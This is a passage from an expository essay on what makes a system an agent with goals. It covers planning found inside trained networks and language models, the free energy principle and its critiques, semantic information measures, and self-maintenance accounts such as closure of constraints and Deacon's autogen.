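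The experimenter again looks for a switch in the agent's choice. The agent will try an action 100 times, and it chooses between the goal of having the action work at most *k* times and the goal of having it work more than *k* times. If the action works 30% of the time, "more than 29" is the better goal at *k* = 29, with a 54% chance of coming true, and "at most 30" is the better goal at *k* = 30, with a 55% chance. An ideal agent therefore switches goals between *k* = 29 and *k* = 30, which reveals the action's success rate.

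These theorems cannot serve as a definition of agency, because they show that a sufficiently adaptable agent has a model but not that everything with a model is an agent. A weather-forecasting program may contain an excellent model without pursuing any goal. The theorems also do not show that the agent consults its model, since "has a model" means only that the policies contain enough information for someone to reconstruct it.

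The second assumption is more useful for separating the mouse from the ball. If the ball is on a tray that tilts left or right at random, rolling towards the lower side is best however often the tray tilts each way, because the best direction depends only on the current tilt. The same policy is best in every version of the environment, so the theorem does not apply and the ball needs no model. But if the mouse has to choose a side before it can smell the cheese, its best choice depends on how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and nothing it currently senses can substitute for knowing that.

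### Planning in trained networks

Whether a trained network searches is an empirical question, and researchers have found good evidence of planning in a few cases. Some of it comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, with no built-in planning algorithm. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the network's internal activity where it would later move and where it would push the boxes. When they altered that activity to represent a different plan, the network's behaviour changed accordingly.

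The plans also improved when the network had extra time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues found that it extended its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as a two-way search algorithm does. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues could predict a similar network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that this network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

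Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the program's usual search. In positions with a single clear best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the network's activity on the squares of those future moves affected its current move unusually strongly. This shows that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not that it compares many. The Sokoban network is the better candidate for an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although it is still unclear whether it explicitly represents an objective.

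Language models also plan in some tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before writing the second line, the model had internal activity representing possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Representing two rhymes and writing towards one of them resembles selection on a very small scale.

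These results divide the last of the eight test cases into two kinds of system. Two networks with fixed weights can play equally well while one searches and the other relies on learned rules of thumb. We can't tell which one searches just from knowing that their weights are fixed.

### Detecting goals from activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness more directly by comparing three ways of generating a policy at random. The first picks any policy. The second picks a random reward for every situation and finds a nearly optimal policy for those rewards. The third does the same but gives significant rewards in only a few situations, so a good policy must look further ahead. They measure a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under one method to its probability under a less demanding one. If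 both methods are equally likely beforehand and a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy came from the more demanding one, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The first test used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with 10 states and four actions. Half were paired with optimal policies and the rest with random ones. The most informative feature was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often. This makes sense when rewards are scattered at random, but it could count against a system, such as a thermostat, whose goal is to keep something the same.

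Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still tell these versions apart when the researchers fine-tuned them on a second set of problems. It placed the ten-token models between the other two kinds and identified models trained on every token with over 70% accuracy.

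The classifier clearly detects something about training, but that may be the amount of feedback rather than goal-directedness. A model that learns from one token per text gets much less feedback than one that learns from all of them. Learning from fewer tokens also isn't obviously like having a distant goal. Testing a probe requires models known to be goal-directed, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which models are. The Sokoban experiments are more convincing because the researchers changed the plan and saw the behaviour change.

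### Does a rock compute?

All these definitions assume that there is a fact about which computation a system carries out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation. A rock passes through a long series of slightly different physical states as it warms and cools. Someone could label the first state "consider moving the knight", the second "score that move" and so on, until the labels match a complete run of a chess program. John Searle similarly suggested that some pattern of molecules in the wall behind him was running a word processor. If they are right, the rock searches as much as a computer running the chess program does, and we cannot distinguish them by looking inside.

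The usual reply is that the match must hold for every possible input, not just for a single run. A chess program would have considered different moves if its opponent had played differently, but the labels on the rock don't cover that case. The definition of a machine used by Virgo and colleagues already includes this requirement, because it specifies what every state does on every input. The requirement rules out the labelled rock but not the ball in syrup, whose position matches the Bayesian estimate for every possible series of pushes.

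In a 1996 reply to Putnam, David Chalmers also required the parts of a computation to correspond to separate parts of the object that affect one another in the right way. A chess program stores its candidate moves and their scores in different places, so an engineer can change one score and make the program choose another move. The ball's position has to serve as the belief, the best guess and the action, so nobody can change one without changing the others. The thermostat keeps its target in the dial and its reading in a strip of metal, so turning the dial changes what the thermostat does at a given temperature without changing the reading.

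## Free energy, Markov blankets and information needed for survival

An observer who reads a ball's position as a belief has to supply a model of what the belief is about. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle would instead derive the model from the statistics of the system and its surroundings. It holds, roughly, that anything that persists behind a boundary behaves as if it were inferring what lies beyond it. The principle began as an account of the brain, but *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) applies it to any "thing" that settles into a steady state away from equilibrium.

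### Surprise, free energy and blankets

The surprise of a state is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. If a mouse's body is within its normal temperature range 95% of the time, being in that range has a surprise of 0.05, while a temperature with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Entropy is average surprise, so a system that mostly stays in unsurprising states has low entropy.

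Variational free energy adds a penalty for mistaken beliefs:

F = surprise of the sensations + divergence of the belief from the Bayesian answer

The divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Suppose a mouse hears rustling. A cat is nearby with probability 0.2 and would cause rustling 80% of the time, and without a cat the wind causes it 30% of the time. The total probability of rustling is 0.16 + 0.24, or 0.4, which gives a surprise of 0.92. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cat is now 0.16/0.4, or 0.4. If the mouse still believes it is 0.2, the divergence is 0.09 and the free energy is 1.01. Correcting the belief lowers the free energy to 0.92. To lower it further, the mouse has to change what it senses, for example by going somewhere quieter. *The Markov blankets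 of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes the first kind of change as perception and the second as action.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence. For a brain, these are the states of the sense organs and the muscles. For a bacterium, Friston and colleagues treat the cell surface as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active.

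### From persisting to inferring

The argument in its recent form has five steps:

1. The system follows a fixed rule, with some random jostling, and has settled into a steady state in which each configuration has a fixed long-run probability.
2. Jostling alone would spread the system out over more and more configurations. Since this does not happen, its average motion must carry it back towards probable, unsurprising ones. It may also circulate among configurations that are equally surprising.
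3. Because of the blanket, the internal and active states respond only to each other and to the sensory states. Their average motion also leads towards less surprise.
4. Each state of the blanket goes with a probability distribution over what is outside, and also with an average internal state. That average can therefore stand for the distribution, as if it were a belief about the outside.
5. When the belief is exact, free energy equals surprise. Moving towards less surprise then also lowers free energy, as a program for approximate Bayesian inference does.

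In symbols, the second step is

average velocity = (Q − Γ) × slope of the surprise

where Γ is the strength of the jostling and Q produces the circulation. Take the bead on a wire in a thick liquid, with potential energy V and friction γ. At temperature T, its probability of being at a given point is proportional to e^(−V/kT), so its surprise is V/kT plus a constant. Q is zero and Γ is kT/γ, which makes the average velocity −V′/γ, the bead's usual rule for sliding downhill. "Reducing surprise" is here another name for being pushed down a slope.

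Three beads in a row are enough to illustrate the remaining steps. The beads sit in warm water, whose molecules jostle them. A spring ties each bead to its own resting place, and equally stiff springs join it to its neighbours. The middle bead is a blanket, because anyone who knows its position learns nothing more about one end bead from the position of the other. If the middle bead is 4 micrometres to the right of its resting place, each end bead is on average 2 micrometres to the right of its own. In this example, the left-hand bead is the world and the right-hand bead is the inside of the system. For any position of the middle bead, the right-hand bead's average displacement matches the best estimate of the left-hand bead's displacement, so by the fourth step the right-hand bead "believes" something true about the world. The left-hand bead has an equally good belief about the right-hand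 one.

### Pendulums, flames and the power grid

Friston and colleagues accept such cases. Their example is a mercury thermometer, in which the air temperature is outside, the temperature and volume of the mercury form the blanket, and the height of the column is inside. They hold that one can describe the thermometer either as responding to heat or as inferring the temperature. A candle flame is similar. While it has wax and air, its shape and temperature vary around a steady average, and one could treat the thin zone where hot gas meets the air as its blanket. López-Díaz and Gershenson list pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms as systems that may all be described this way.

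Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the principle covers coupled pendulums, which could make it empty as an account of living things. They therefore distinguish two kinds of active inference, their term for reducing free energy through both perception and action. Every system with a Markov blanket performs "mere" active inference. Only systems that perform "adaptive" active inference can change how their senses and movements connect them to their surroundings, and the paper reserves the term "autonomous" for these. A mouse can turn its head, hide or leave, but two pendulums hanging from the same beam cannot change how the beam joins them.

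The distinction is sensible, but it now depends on the word "modulate", when the free energy principle was meant to provide it. A bead tree also changes which charge reaches it when it swings to a new position, and a flame draws in more air when it burns harder. Kirchhoff and colleagues would presumably not count either as autonomous, but a Markov blanket and falling free energy do not explain why they would exclude them.

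In *Every body's gotta eat*, Kathryn Nave (2022) argues that even sophisticated regulation is not enough for a system to have goals. Her example is the control centre that keeps Britain's transmission lines at 400 kilovolts, which forecasts demand and can call on a hydroelectric station when demand surges. The centre depends weakly on its own success, because a long blackout would eventually shut it down. But its transistors and wires would survive and it could start again when the power returned, whereas a bacterium's enzymes and membrane fall apart without the activity they make possible. Nave traces the difference to self-production, and concludes that defenders of the free energy principle must either treat talk of goals as a convenient fiction or attribute goals to pendulums too.

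She also argues that no fixed set of equations can specify in advance everything an organism may come to do, which would undermine the first step of the argument. Even without that claim, the argument has a problem, because a mouse grows, ages and dies, and so has no steady state over its lifetime. *As One and Many*, a 2025 paper on active inference in groups, notes that newer versions of the principle, based on whole paths through time, do not need a steady state. These versions apply to more systems, so they make it no easier to exclude pendulums and flames.

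### Which steps fail

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined Friston's 2013 version of the argument and found that the literature defined Markov blankets in two ways. One definition requires that the inside and outside do not influence each other directly, and the other that they are statistically independent given the blanket. Neither implies the other. In one counterexample, four variables are coupled, but the internal and external ones do not influence each other directly. At steady state, these still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket. Such correlations arise because influences travel through the blanket over time, and its present values do not fully record those past influences.

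In the 2013 version, the supposed belief depended on the internal state at each moment. Biehl and colleagues proved that a suitable belief need not exist, and that when one does, it can be arbitrarily far from the Bayesian answer. In the row of beads, for example, the right-hand bead may be 2 micrometres to the right because the middle bead is at 4, or because a random knock sent it there while the middle bead was at 0. The correct estimate for the left-hand bead is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the right-hand bead's position alone cannot determine it.

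Friston and colleagues reply that the principle applies only where both definitions of a blanket hold, and that the belief depends on the average internal state for a given blanket, not on the state at any one moment. They concede that early papers left out both points. They also argue that the size of the divergence between free energy and surprise doesn't matter as long as it is the same everywhere. A constant divergence, whether 0.1 or 100, leaves the two slopes equal, so the system moves in the same direction. But they acknowledge that nothing guarantees a constant divergence.

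Biehl and colleagues had already pointed out that the version based on averages is a different proposal, and that it has its own difficulty because the average internal state depends entirely on the blanket. In the row of beads, this average is half the displacement of the middle bead, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside. The actual position of the right-hand bead predicts the position of the left-hand bead less well than the middle bead's position does.

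*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines how many systems meet the revised conditions. It studies linear systems with weak links between their parts, the simplest that could show the required behaviour, and finds that the conditions hold only in a very narrow range of cases. The blanket has to exist, and no circulation can link the inside to the outside. In the systems studied, this generally required the agent and its environment to influence each other symmetrically, which living things and their environments rarely do. For example, a mouse reacts strongly to the smell of a cat but barely affects the smell.

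Springs, by contrast, pull equally hard on both ends. The row of beads therefore has an exact blanket and no circulation, and adding a fourth bead to give it separate sensory and active states would change neither fact. The mouse probably has an approximate blanket at best. Excluding systems at equilibrium would rule out the beads but not a convection cell, so the principle would still not separate organisms from dissipative structures.

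Aguilera and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions about behaviour from averages. In a simple case of the kind they describe, an external variable *y* changes at a rate of −*y* + 3*b* and a blanket variable *b* changes at a rate of −*y* − *b*, with equal random noise in both. When *b* is 3, *y* is on average 1 and its average rate of change is −1 + 9, or 8 per second, so *y* appears to be moving away from zero. But *b* is meanwhile falling at an average of 4 per second, and apart from the noise both variables spiral towards zero. The average for a fixed blanket state gives the wrong direction because it ignores how the blanket is changing.

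Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept these results but deny that they undermine the principle. They blame misleading notation in earlier papers for the idea that the average rate of change equals the rate of change of the average. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. This defence leaves the mathematics intact, but it means the principle cannot be used to test for agency, because a true description of a mouse as inferring would leave open whether it really infers anything, just as it would for a thermometer.

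### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

Kirchhoff and colleagues treat blankets as real features of organisms. They write that a cell whose blanket deteriorates ceases to exist, which suggests something like a membrane. But blankets are formally defined only in terms of probabilities. In a row of 100 beads joined by springs, the beads next to any single bead or stretch of beads form its blanket. All of these blankets meet the definition, but nothing in the row marks off one stretch as a separate thing. In a 2022 critique, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues focused on this gap between a blanket in a model and a boundary in the world.

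Aguilera and colleagues compare the gap to a distinction in neuroscience. Brain regions can be active together without nerve fibres joining them directly, and regions that are joined can show little correlation. Similarly, finding a statistical blanket does not locate a physical boundary. Kirchhoff and colleagues partly accept this, since they hold that an organism's blankets need not coincide with its body. They describe blankets within blankets, from the parts of a cell to elements of the organism's surroundings. That may describe a spider and its web well, but it leaves many boundaries to choose from.

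The mathematics is still under development. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a thesis by a student who worked with Friston, describes the principle as a physicist's intuition that lacked rigorous foundations when the work began, and sets out to supply them. Engineers can use the principle while avoiding most of these disputes, by modelling the states that a machine should occupy and building the machine to reduce free energy under that model. Biehl and colleagues note that their criticisms do not affect work that assumes such an agent from the start. Because of that assumption, such work cannot show which natural systems are agents.

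### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) distinguish syntactic from semantic information and propose a measure of the second. Syntactic information is any statistical correlation between a system and its environment, measured in bits. Semantic information is the part of it that the system needs to go on existing. Two end beads on springs, for example, are correlated, but neither needs the correlation in order to persist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information.

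To apply the measure, a researcher chooses a system, an environment, a starting distribution over their states and a period of time. The researcher runs the system for that period and records its viability at the end, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert define as minus the entropy of the system's state. The researcher then repeats the run with the starting correlations between system and environment scrambled, as if many systems, each in its own environment, were reassigned to environments at random. This leaves the mix of systems and the mix of environments unchanged. The resulting drop in viability is the "viability value" of the information.

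Entropy is a reasonable stand-in for survival because very few arrangements of matter are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 of the ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium gives a living one. A system with high entropy is spread over many arrangements, so it is unlikely to be in one of these few. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, of which 2¹⁰ are viable. If the entropy is 55 bits, the chance of being in a viable one is at most about (100 − 55)/(100 − 10), or one half. But low entropy does not guarantee survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so by this measure a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still count as surviving.

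### Two foragers

Suppose food is at site A or site B with equal probability, and a forager has time to reach only one of them. It starts with 1 bit of information, which is where the food is. For simplicity, the living forager has a single state and the dead one has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely states. The informed forager always eats, so its final entropy is 0. If its knowledge is scrambled, it goes to the wrong site half the time and starves. Its final entropy is then 1 bit for the uncertainty over whether it is alive, plus half of 100 bits, for a total of 51 bits. The viability value of its one bit of knowledge is the difference between the two entropies, 51 bits.

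A perverse forager that always walks away from the food starves every time, so its entropy is 100 bits. Scrambling its knowledge lowers the entropy to 51 bits, because the forager then sometimes reaches the food by accident. The value of its information is therefore −49 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard negative values as an advantage, since a theory of meaning should allow a system to misrepresent its world. Negative values also distinguish the two foragers, which have the same amount of information.

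Suppose the forager carries 1 bit about the food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. The full shuffle destroys all 1,001 bits, so it does not show which ones matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore look for the partial scrambling that removes the most information without changing viability. The information that remains is the semantic information, which here is the 1 bit about the food.

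They tested this in a simulation with five sites in a row. The agent starts at the middle site and can eat food from one site away. It knows which site the food is at, which gives it log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. Only 1.37 of these bits are semantic, because the agent can eat at once if the food is at any of the three central sites and doesn't need to know which one. Scrambling all the information reduced the agent's viability by 22.1 bits after five time steps, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information. An agent that fled from the food also had 1.37 bits of semantic information, but its information had a viability value of −13.7 bits.

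Information can bring a system far more energy than the work needed to acquire it. At room temperature, acquiring one bit generally takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. In another of their examples, the bit tells a system which of two places holds a hamburger with a million joules of energy. Without that bit, the system gets half a million joules less on average.

### Rocks, hurricanes, bacteria and flames

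Kolchinsky and Wolpert also discuss several real systems without calculating values for them. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble over a year, so their information has almost no viability value. A hurricane, which is a dissipative structure, will also persist over an hour if it swaps places with another hurricane above a different stretch of warm ocean. A bird that has hidden food for the winter does much worse if moved to a random forest, because its memories no longer match the hiding places. Like the rocks, the end beads and the thermometer soon adjust to their new surroundings and last just as long.

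A bacterium gets most of its useful information while it swims. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a second measure, which leaves the starting state alone and scrambles the flow of information from the environment to the system at each step. With this flow scrambled, a bacterium would tumble at the wrong moments and find less food. A mutant that sensed food and swam away from it would have a negative score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast bacteria with convection cells, which they call "passive" because the cells emerge whenever the conditions at their boundaries are right.

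Unlike the free energy principle, this treatment gives the expected answers and a reason for them. But the hurricane scores low only if its new surroundings also have warm water and cool air. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not discuss flames, but a flame shows why this condition matters. If someone moves a flame to an identical candle, it keeps burning, so its information appears to have no value. But if there is only one candle, which stands at site A or site B with equal probability, and the flame is always on its wick, then the flame's location carries 1 bit of information about where the wax is. Scrambling puts half the flames at the empty site, where they go out. If a burning flame counts as one state wherever it is, and an extinguished one as 2¹⁰⁰ states, the flame's bit is worth 51 bits, the same as the forager's.

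Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on the starting distribution, the period of time and the division between system and environment. To make these choices less subjective, they suggest picking the ones that give the highest values, which might also locate agents automatically. For the flame, that rule would favour arrangements like the single candle, in which the flame scores as high as the forager.

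Their second measure deals with this case better. It leaves every flame on its wick and scrambles only how the flame responds to its surroundings. Since a flame at A always has wax at A, there is nothing to scramble, and its score is zero. A forager that starts between the two sites and has to look for the food would score well. The result for the bead trees is less clear, because a tree's tip responds to where the charge is. A tree's score would depend on how much sooner it would fall apart if its movements no longer followed the charge. When gates confined a tree to a place with less current, it still held together, so the difference may be small.

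### A network that does not need what it knows

A trained Go network with fixed weights has a lot of information about which moves win. If someone scrambled the board positions it receives, it would play badly, but its file would remain on the disk unchanged, so the information has a viability value of zero. By this measure the network is like the rock, although Orseau and colleagues' method classifies it as one of the clearest agents.

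The result changes if the owner deletes any network that loses too often. Over a period long enough to include the deletion, playing well keeps the network in existence, so its information about the board becomes semantic. Its weights and moves can be the same as those of a network that nobody would delete.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their focus on survival by arguing that a system with almost any long-term goal has to keep existing to pursue it. They also note that viability, unlike a utility function, applies to every physical system. But succeeding at a goal doesn't always help a system survive. The go network can fail at no risk to itself, and a honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. The bee's information about the bear's location has a negative viability value for the bee, even though it guides the sting. The same information may have a positive value for the colony.

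## Self-maintenance as the source of goals

Kolchinsky and Wolpert used survival to measure which information matters to a system. Many biologists and philosophers go further and treat self-maintenance as the source of goals. In their view, things can go well or badly only for a system that must keep acting to exist, and only such a system has goals of its own.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), object that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "action" and "goal", which need defining too. They propose three conditions:

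1. **Individuality:** the system sets itself apart from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line.
2. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings.
3. **Normativity:** its activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another observer, without end. An organism avoids this regress because it builds and repairs the body that separates it from everything else.

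The second condition is the hardest to make exact. Requiring the system to supply the energy would exclude a gliding bird, as Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition does. Measuring which side has more statistical influence does not work either, because a diver and a person who falls off a cliff move through the air in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on "modulation". If S is the state of the system and E that of its surroundings, then

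dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

In the first two equations, the system and its surroundings have the same role, since each affects the other. Q stands for the conditions that shape this exchange, and p is one of them, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock. In the third equation, the system changes p at certain times, which the surroundings typically do not do. The diver changes p by jumping, which takes a few muscle movements and replaces standing with free fall.

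Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it helps the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

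Only the bacterium is an agent in these interactions. The table works well for clear cases, but a candle flame is harder to classify. The flame creates an air current that changes how it burns. It modulates its surroundings if that current is one of the conditions in Q, but only interacts with them if the current is just part of E. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that their account of modulation is incomplete.

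Their full definition replaces the three conditions with a kind of organisation that would produce them. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other and would run down if isolated. The network must also adjust its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of its processes. These processes need not be chemical, so a network of habits or of patterns of brain activity could qualify. Life is therefore sufficient for agency on this account, but not necessary.

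### Autopoiesis and closure of constraints

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components, inside a boundary that it also produces. Their smallest example is the cell, whose metabolism makes the membrane that holds the metabolism together. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that Maturana and Varela at first called such systems purposeless and held that purposes exist only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. He and Andreas Weber attributed "intrinsic teleology", or built-in purpose, to living things in an article published in 2002, after Varela's death.

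Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that the theory of autopoiesis does not specify what the circle consists of. Nature is full of cycles. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back, but nobody thinks that the water cycle has a goal. To find what is special about organisms, Montévil and Mossio separate processes, in which things change or get used up, from the constraints that direct those processes. Suppose a process turns A into B. Then C is a constraint on the process, over a given time scale, if it meets two conditions:

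1. A turns into B differently when C acts on the process.
2. The aspects of C that make this difference are the same after the process as before it.

Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen because they carry it close to every cell and keep their shape while doing so. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up. It binds to other molecules and changes briefly, but returns to its original form by the end of the reaction. Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale, because nothing in a cell lasts for ever. If an enzyme takes a hundredth of a second for each reaction and lasts for a day, it goes through 8.64 million reactions. It is a constraint on the time scale of a single reaction, but over several days it is a perishable product that the cell has to replace.

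Fuel is not a constraint, because the process consumes it. When a heart beats, its muscle cells use up chemical energy, but the arrangement of fibres and chambers that turns this energy into moving blood stays the same from one beat to the next.

One constraint depends on another if the second directs a process that produces or repairs the features that make the first a constraint. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, make enzymes without being changed by the process, so the enzymes depend on the ribosomes. One of those enzymes, RNA polymerase, makes the RNA that ribosomes largely consist of, so the ribosomes also depend on the enzyme. Montévil and Mossio call this mutual dependence closure of constraints. A ramp that directs a rolling ball lacks closure because the ball's motion does not help maintain the ramp.

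Closure involves parts that depend on each other for their continued existence, as a cell's RNA polymerase and ribosomes do. If half of the polymerase decays each day and the ribosomes stop working, only 1/1,024 of it is left after ten days, and the cell soon cannot make new ribosomes either. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2017) argues that this mutual dependence gives an organism ends of its own, since the effects of its activity help create the conditions for its existence. The effects that explain today's enzyme lie in the past, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

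### The plates and the roll

In the heated fluid layer, the two plates constrain the flow by holding the fluid in place and keeping its top and bottom at different temperatures. The flow neither made the plates nor repairs them, and they remain if someone drains the fluid. In a cell, enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their ingredients from drifting away.

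The convection roll itself is a more complicated case. It guides each parcel of fluid around and hardly changes while the parcel completes a circuit, so it meets both conditions for a constraint. The moving parcels also keep the roll going. A convection cell therefore contains one constraint that maintains itself. García-Valdecasas, Mossio and the philosopher Alvaro Moreno call this a minimal form of self-determination. They reserve the term "closure" for systems in which several constraints maintain one another and take over some of the outside conditions that the system needs.

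How many constraints a system has can depend on how one counts. Two neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions and share the fluid that rises or sinks between them. If they are two constraints that support each other, the layer would seem to have closure after all. The philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure fits many simple systems that nobody would call living. A defender can reply that a roll does not need a neighbour, because a single roll keeps turning in a box about as wide as it is deep, whereas a cell without ribosomes cannot replace its RNA polymerase. This reply works for the rolls, but not for every simple system. In a hurricane, low pressure draws in moist air and the heat released by the moisture keeps the pressure low, so each sustains the other, although neither produces the ocean below.

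### A candle flame and a bacterium

A candle flame maintains more of the conditions it depends on than a convection roll does, because it melts its wax and draws in air. Bickhard calls such a system "self-maintenant". He calls the bacterium "recursively self-maintenant", because it also maintains its ability to maintain itself when conditions change. The bacterium can switch between two ways of moving, whereas the flame can do only one thing.

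This simple switching is enough to move a bacterium towards sugar without it knowing where the sugar is. Suppose the bacterium swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres per second and is equally likely to go either way on each run. If every run lasts one second, it makes no progress on average. If it extends its runs to 1.5 seconds whenever the sugar concentration is rising, an average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres towards the sugar and 20 away, a gain of 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds.

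Bickhard also uses this contrast to explain error. Swimming on is the right response only if it leads the bacterium to something it can use. If the bacterium follows a sweetener that it cannot digest, it spends energy and gets none back, so it has made a mistake by its own standard. A flame can go out, but it cannot make a mistake of this kind because it does not choose between responses.

Switching alone is not enough, because a thermostat also switches, and adding switching to a flame is not enough either. Suppose a lantern has a metal strip that bends as it cools and opens an air vent, so that a weakening flame gets more air and recovers. The lantern and flame together now have a self-maintaining process and two settings that they switch between as needed, but most people would still see a candle in a well-designed holder. The lantern lacks closure, because the flame does nothing to produce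 the strip, which lasts just as long when the flame is out. The bacterium, in contrast, builds and replaces the receptors and rotating filaments that it switches with.

### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has tried to work out the simplest chemical system that would have a goal of its own. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) distinguish two kinds of process. A "terminal" process runs until some quantity reaches a maximum or minimum and no further change is possible, as when sugar spreads evenly through tea. A "target-directed" process does work to reach or keep a state that would not otherwise come about.

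Deacon and García-Valdecasas class convection cells and other self-organising patterns as terminal. Such a pattern uses up the gradient that drives it. Its form comes from that gradient and the material rather than from an individual self, and it contains nothing from which it could copy itself. Part of their argument relies on the maximum entropy production principle, which has ordinary counterexamples, such as a warming resistor. The weaker claim that these patterns use up their own gradients, as a flame burns up its candle, would be enough for their argument.

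The autogen is a hypothetical particle that resembles a simple virus without genes. It works in this way:

1. Two catalysts make each other. The first turns one raw material into the second catalyst, and the second turns another raw material into the first, so both multiply quickly.
2. One of these reactions also yields a by-product whose molecules stick together to form a closed shell, as the proteins in a virus's coat do.
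3. Shells grow fastest where the by-product is most concentrated. The catalysts are there too, so a shell tends to close around some of them.
4. The closed shell cuts the catalysts off from their raw materials, and the reactions stop.
5. If the shell breaks open where raw materials are plentiful, the reactions start again and produce new shell molecules. These repair the particle or form more than one.

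Either process would end if it ran alone. The catalysts would use up their raw materials and drift apart, and the growing shell would run out of shell molecules. In the autogen, the catalysts keep supplying shell molecules, and the shell stops the catalysts from drifting apart or using up their raw materials. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, call this mutual dependence a "hologenic" constraint. The constraint survives repeated cycles of damage and repair even if new molecules replace all the old ones, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon regard it as the beneficiary of the repairs.

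The model is meant to show that a system with an end of its own can arise from two processes that have none, with no designer and no genes. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call it a proof of principle, but also still a "molecular thought experiment", and they describe no laboratory version. Chemists are familiar with both catalysts that make one another and shells that assemble themselves, but coupling the two is difficult. A small protein diffuses about a micrometre through water in roughly two milliseconds, and virus shells generally take far longer to assemble. The catalysts from a broken autogen would diffuse away before a new shell closed, unless the reactions replaced them fast enough.

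Even a working autogen would not clearly have a goal. Its target is a closed, inert particle, which looks rather like a terminal state. Some bicycle tyres contain a liquid that hardens in a puncture, and they too return to being closed. Unlike the tyre, the autogen makes new sealant, but closure of constraints already describes that difference. The autogen also has only one response, like the flame. It reacts whenever it is open, and it can break open where there are no raw materials and be lost. A variant whose shell weakened when raw materials stuck to it would open mostly where it could repair itself, which would make it slightly more like the bacterium.

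### Catalysts in a flask

García-Valdecasas argues that ordinary chemistry already meets the definition of self-production. Suppose molecule A catalyses the production of B, B catalyses the production of C, and C catalyses the production of A. The set regenerates itself, forms a kind of unit and can recover from disturbances, but hardly anyone would say it has a purpose.

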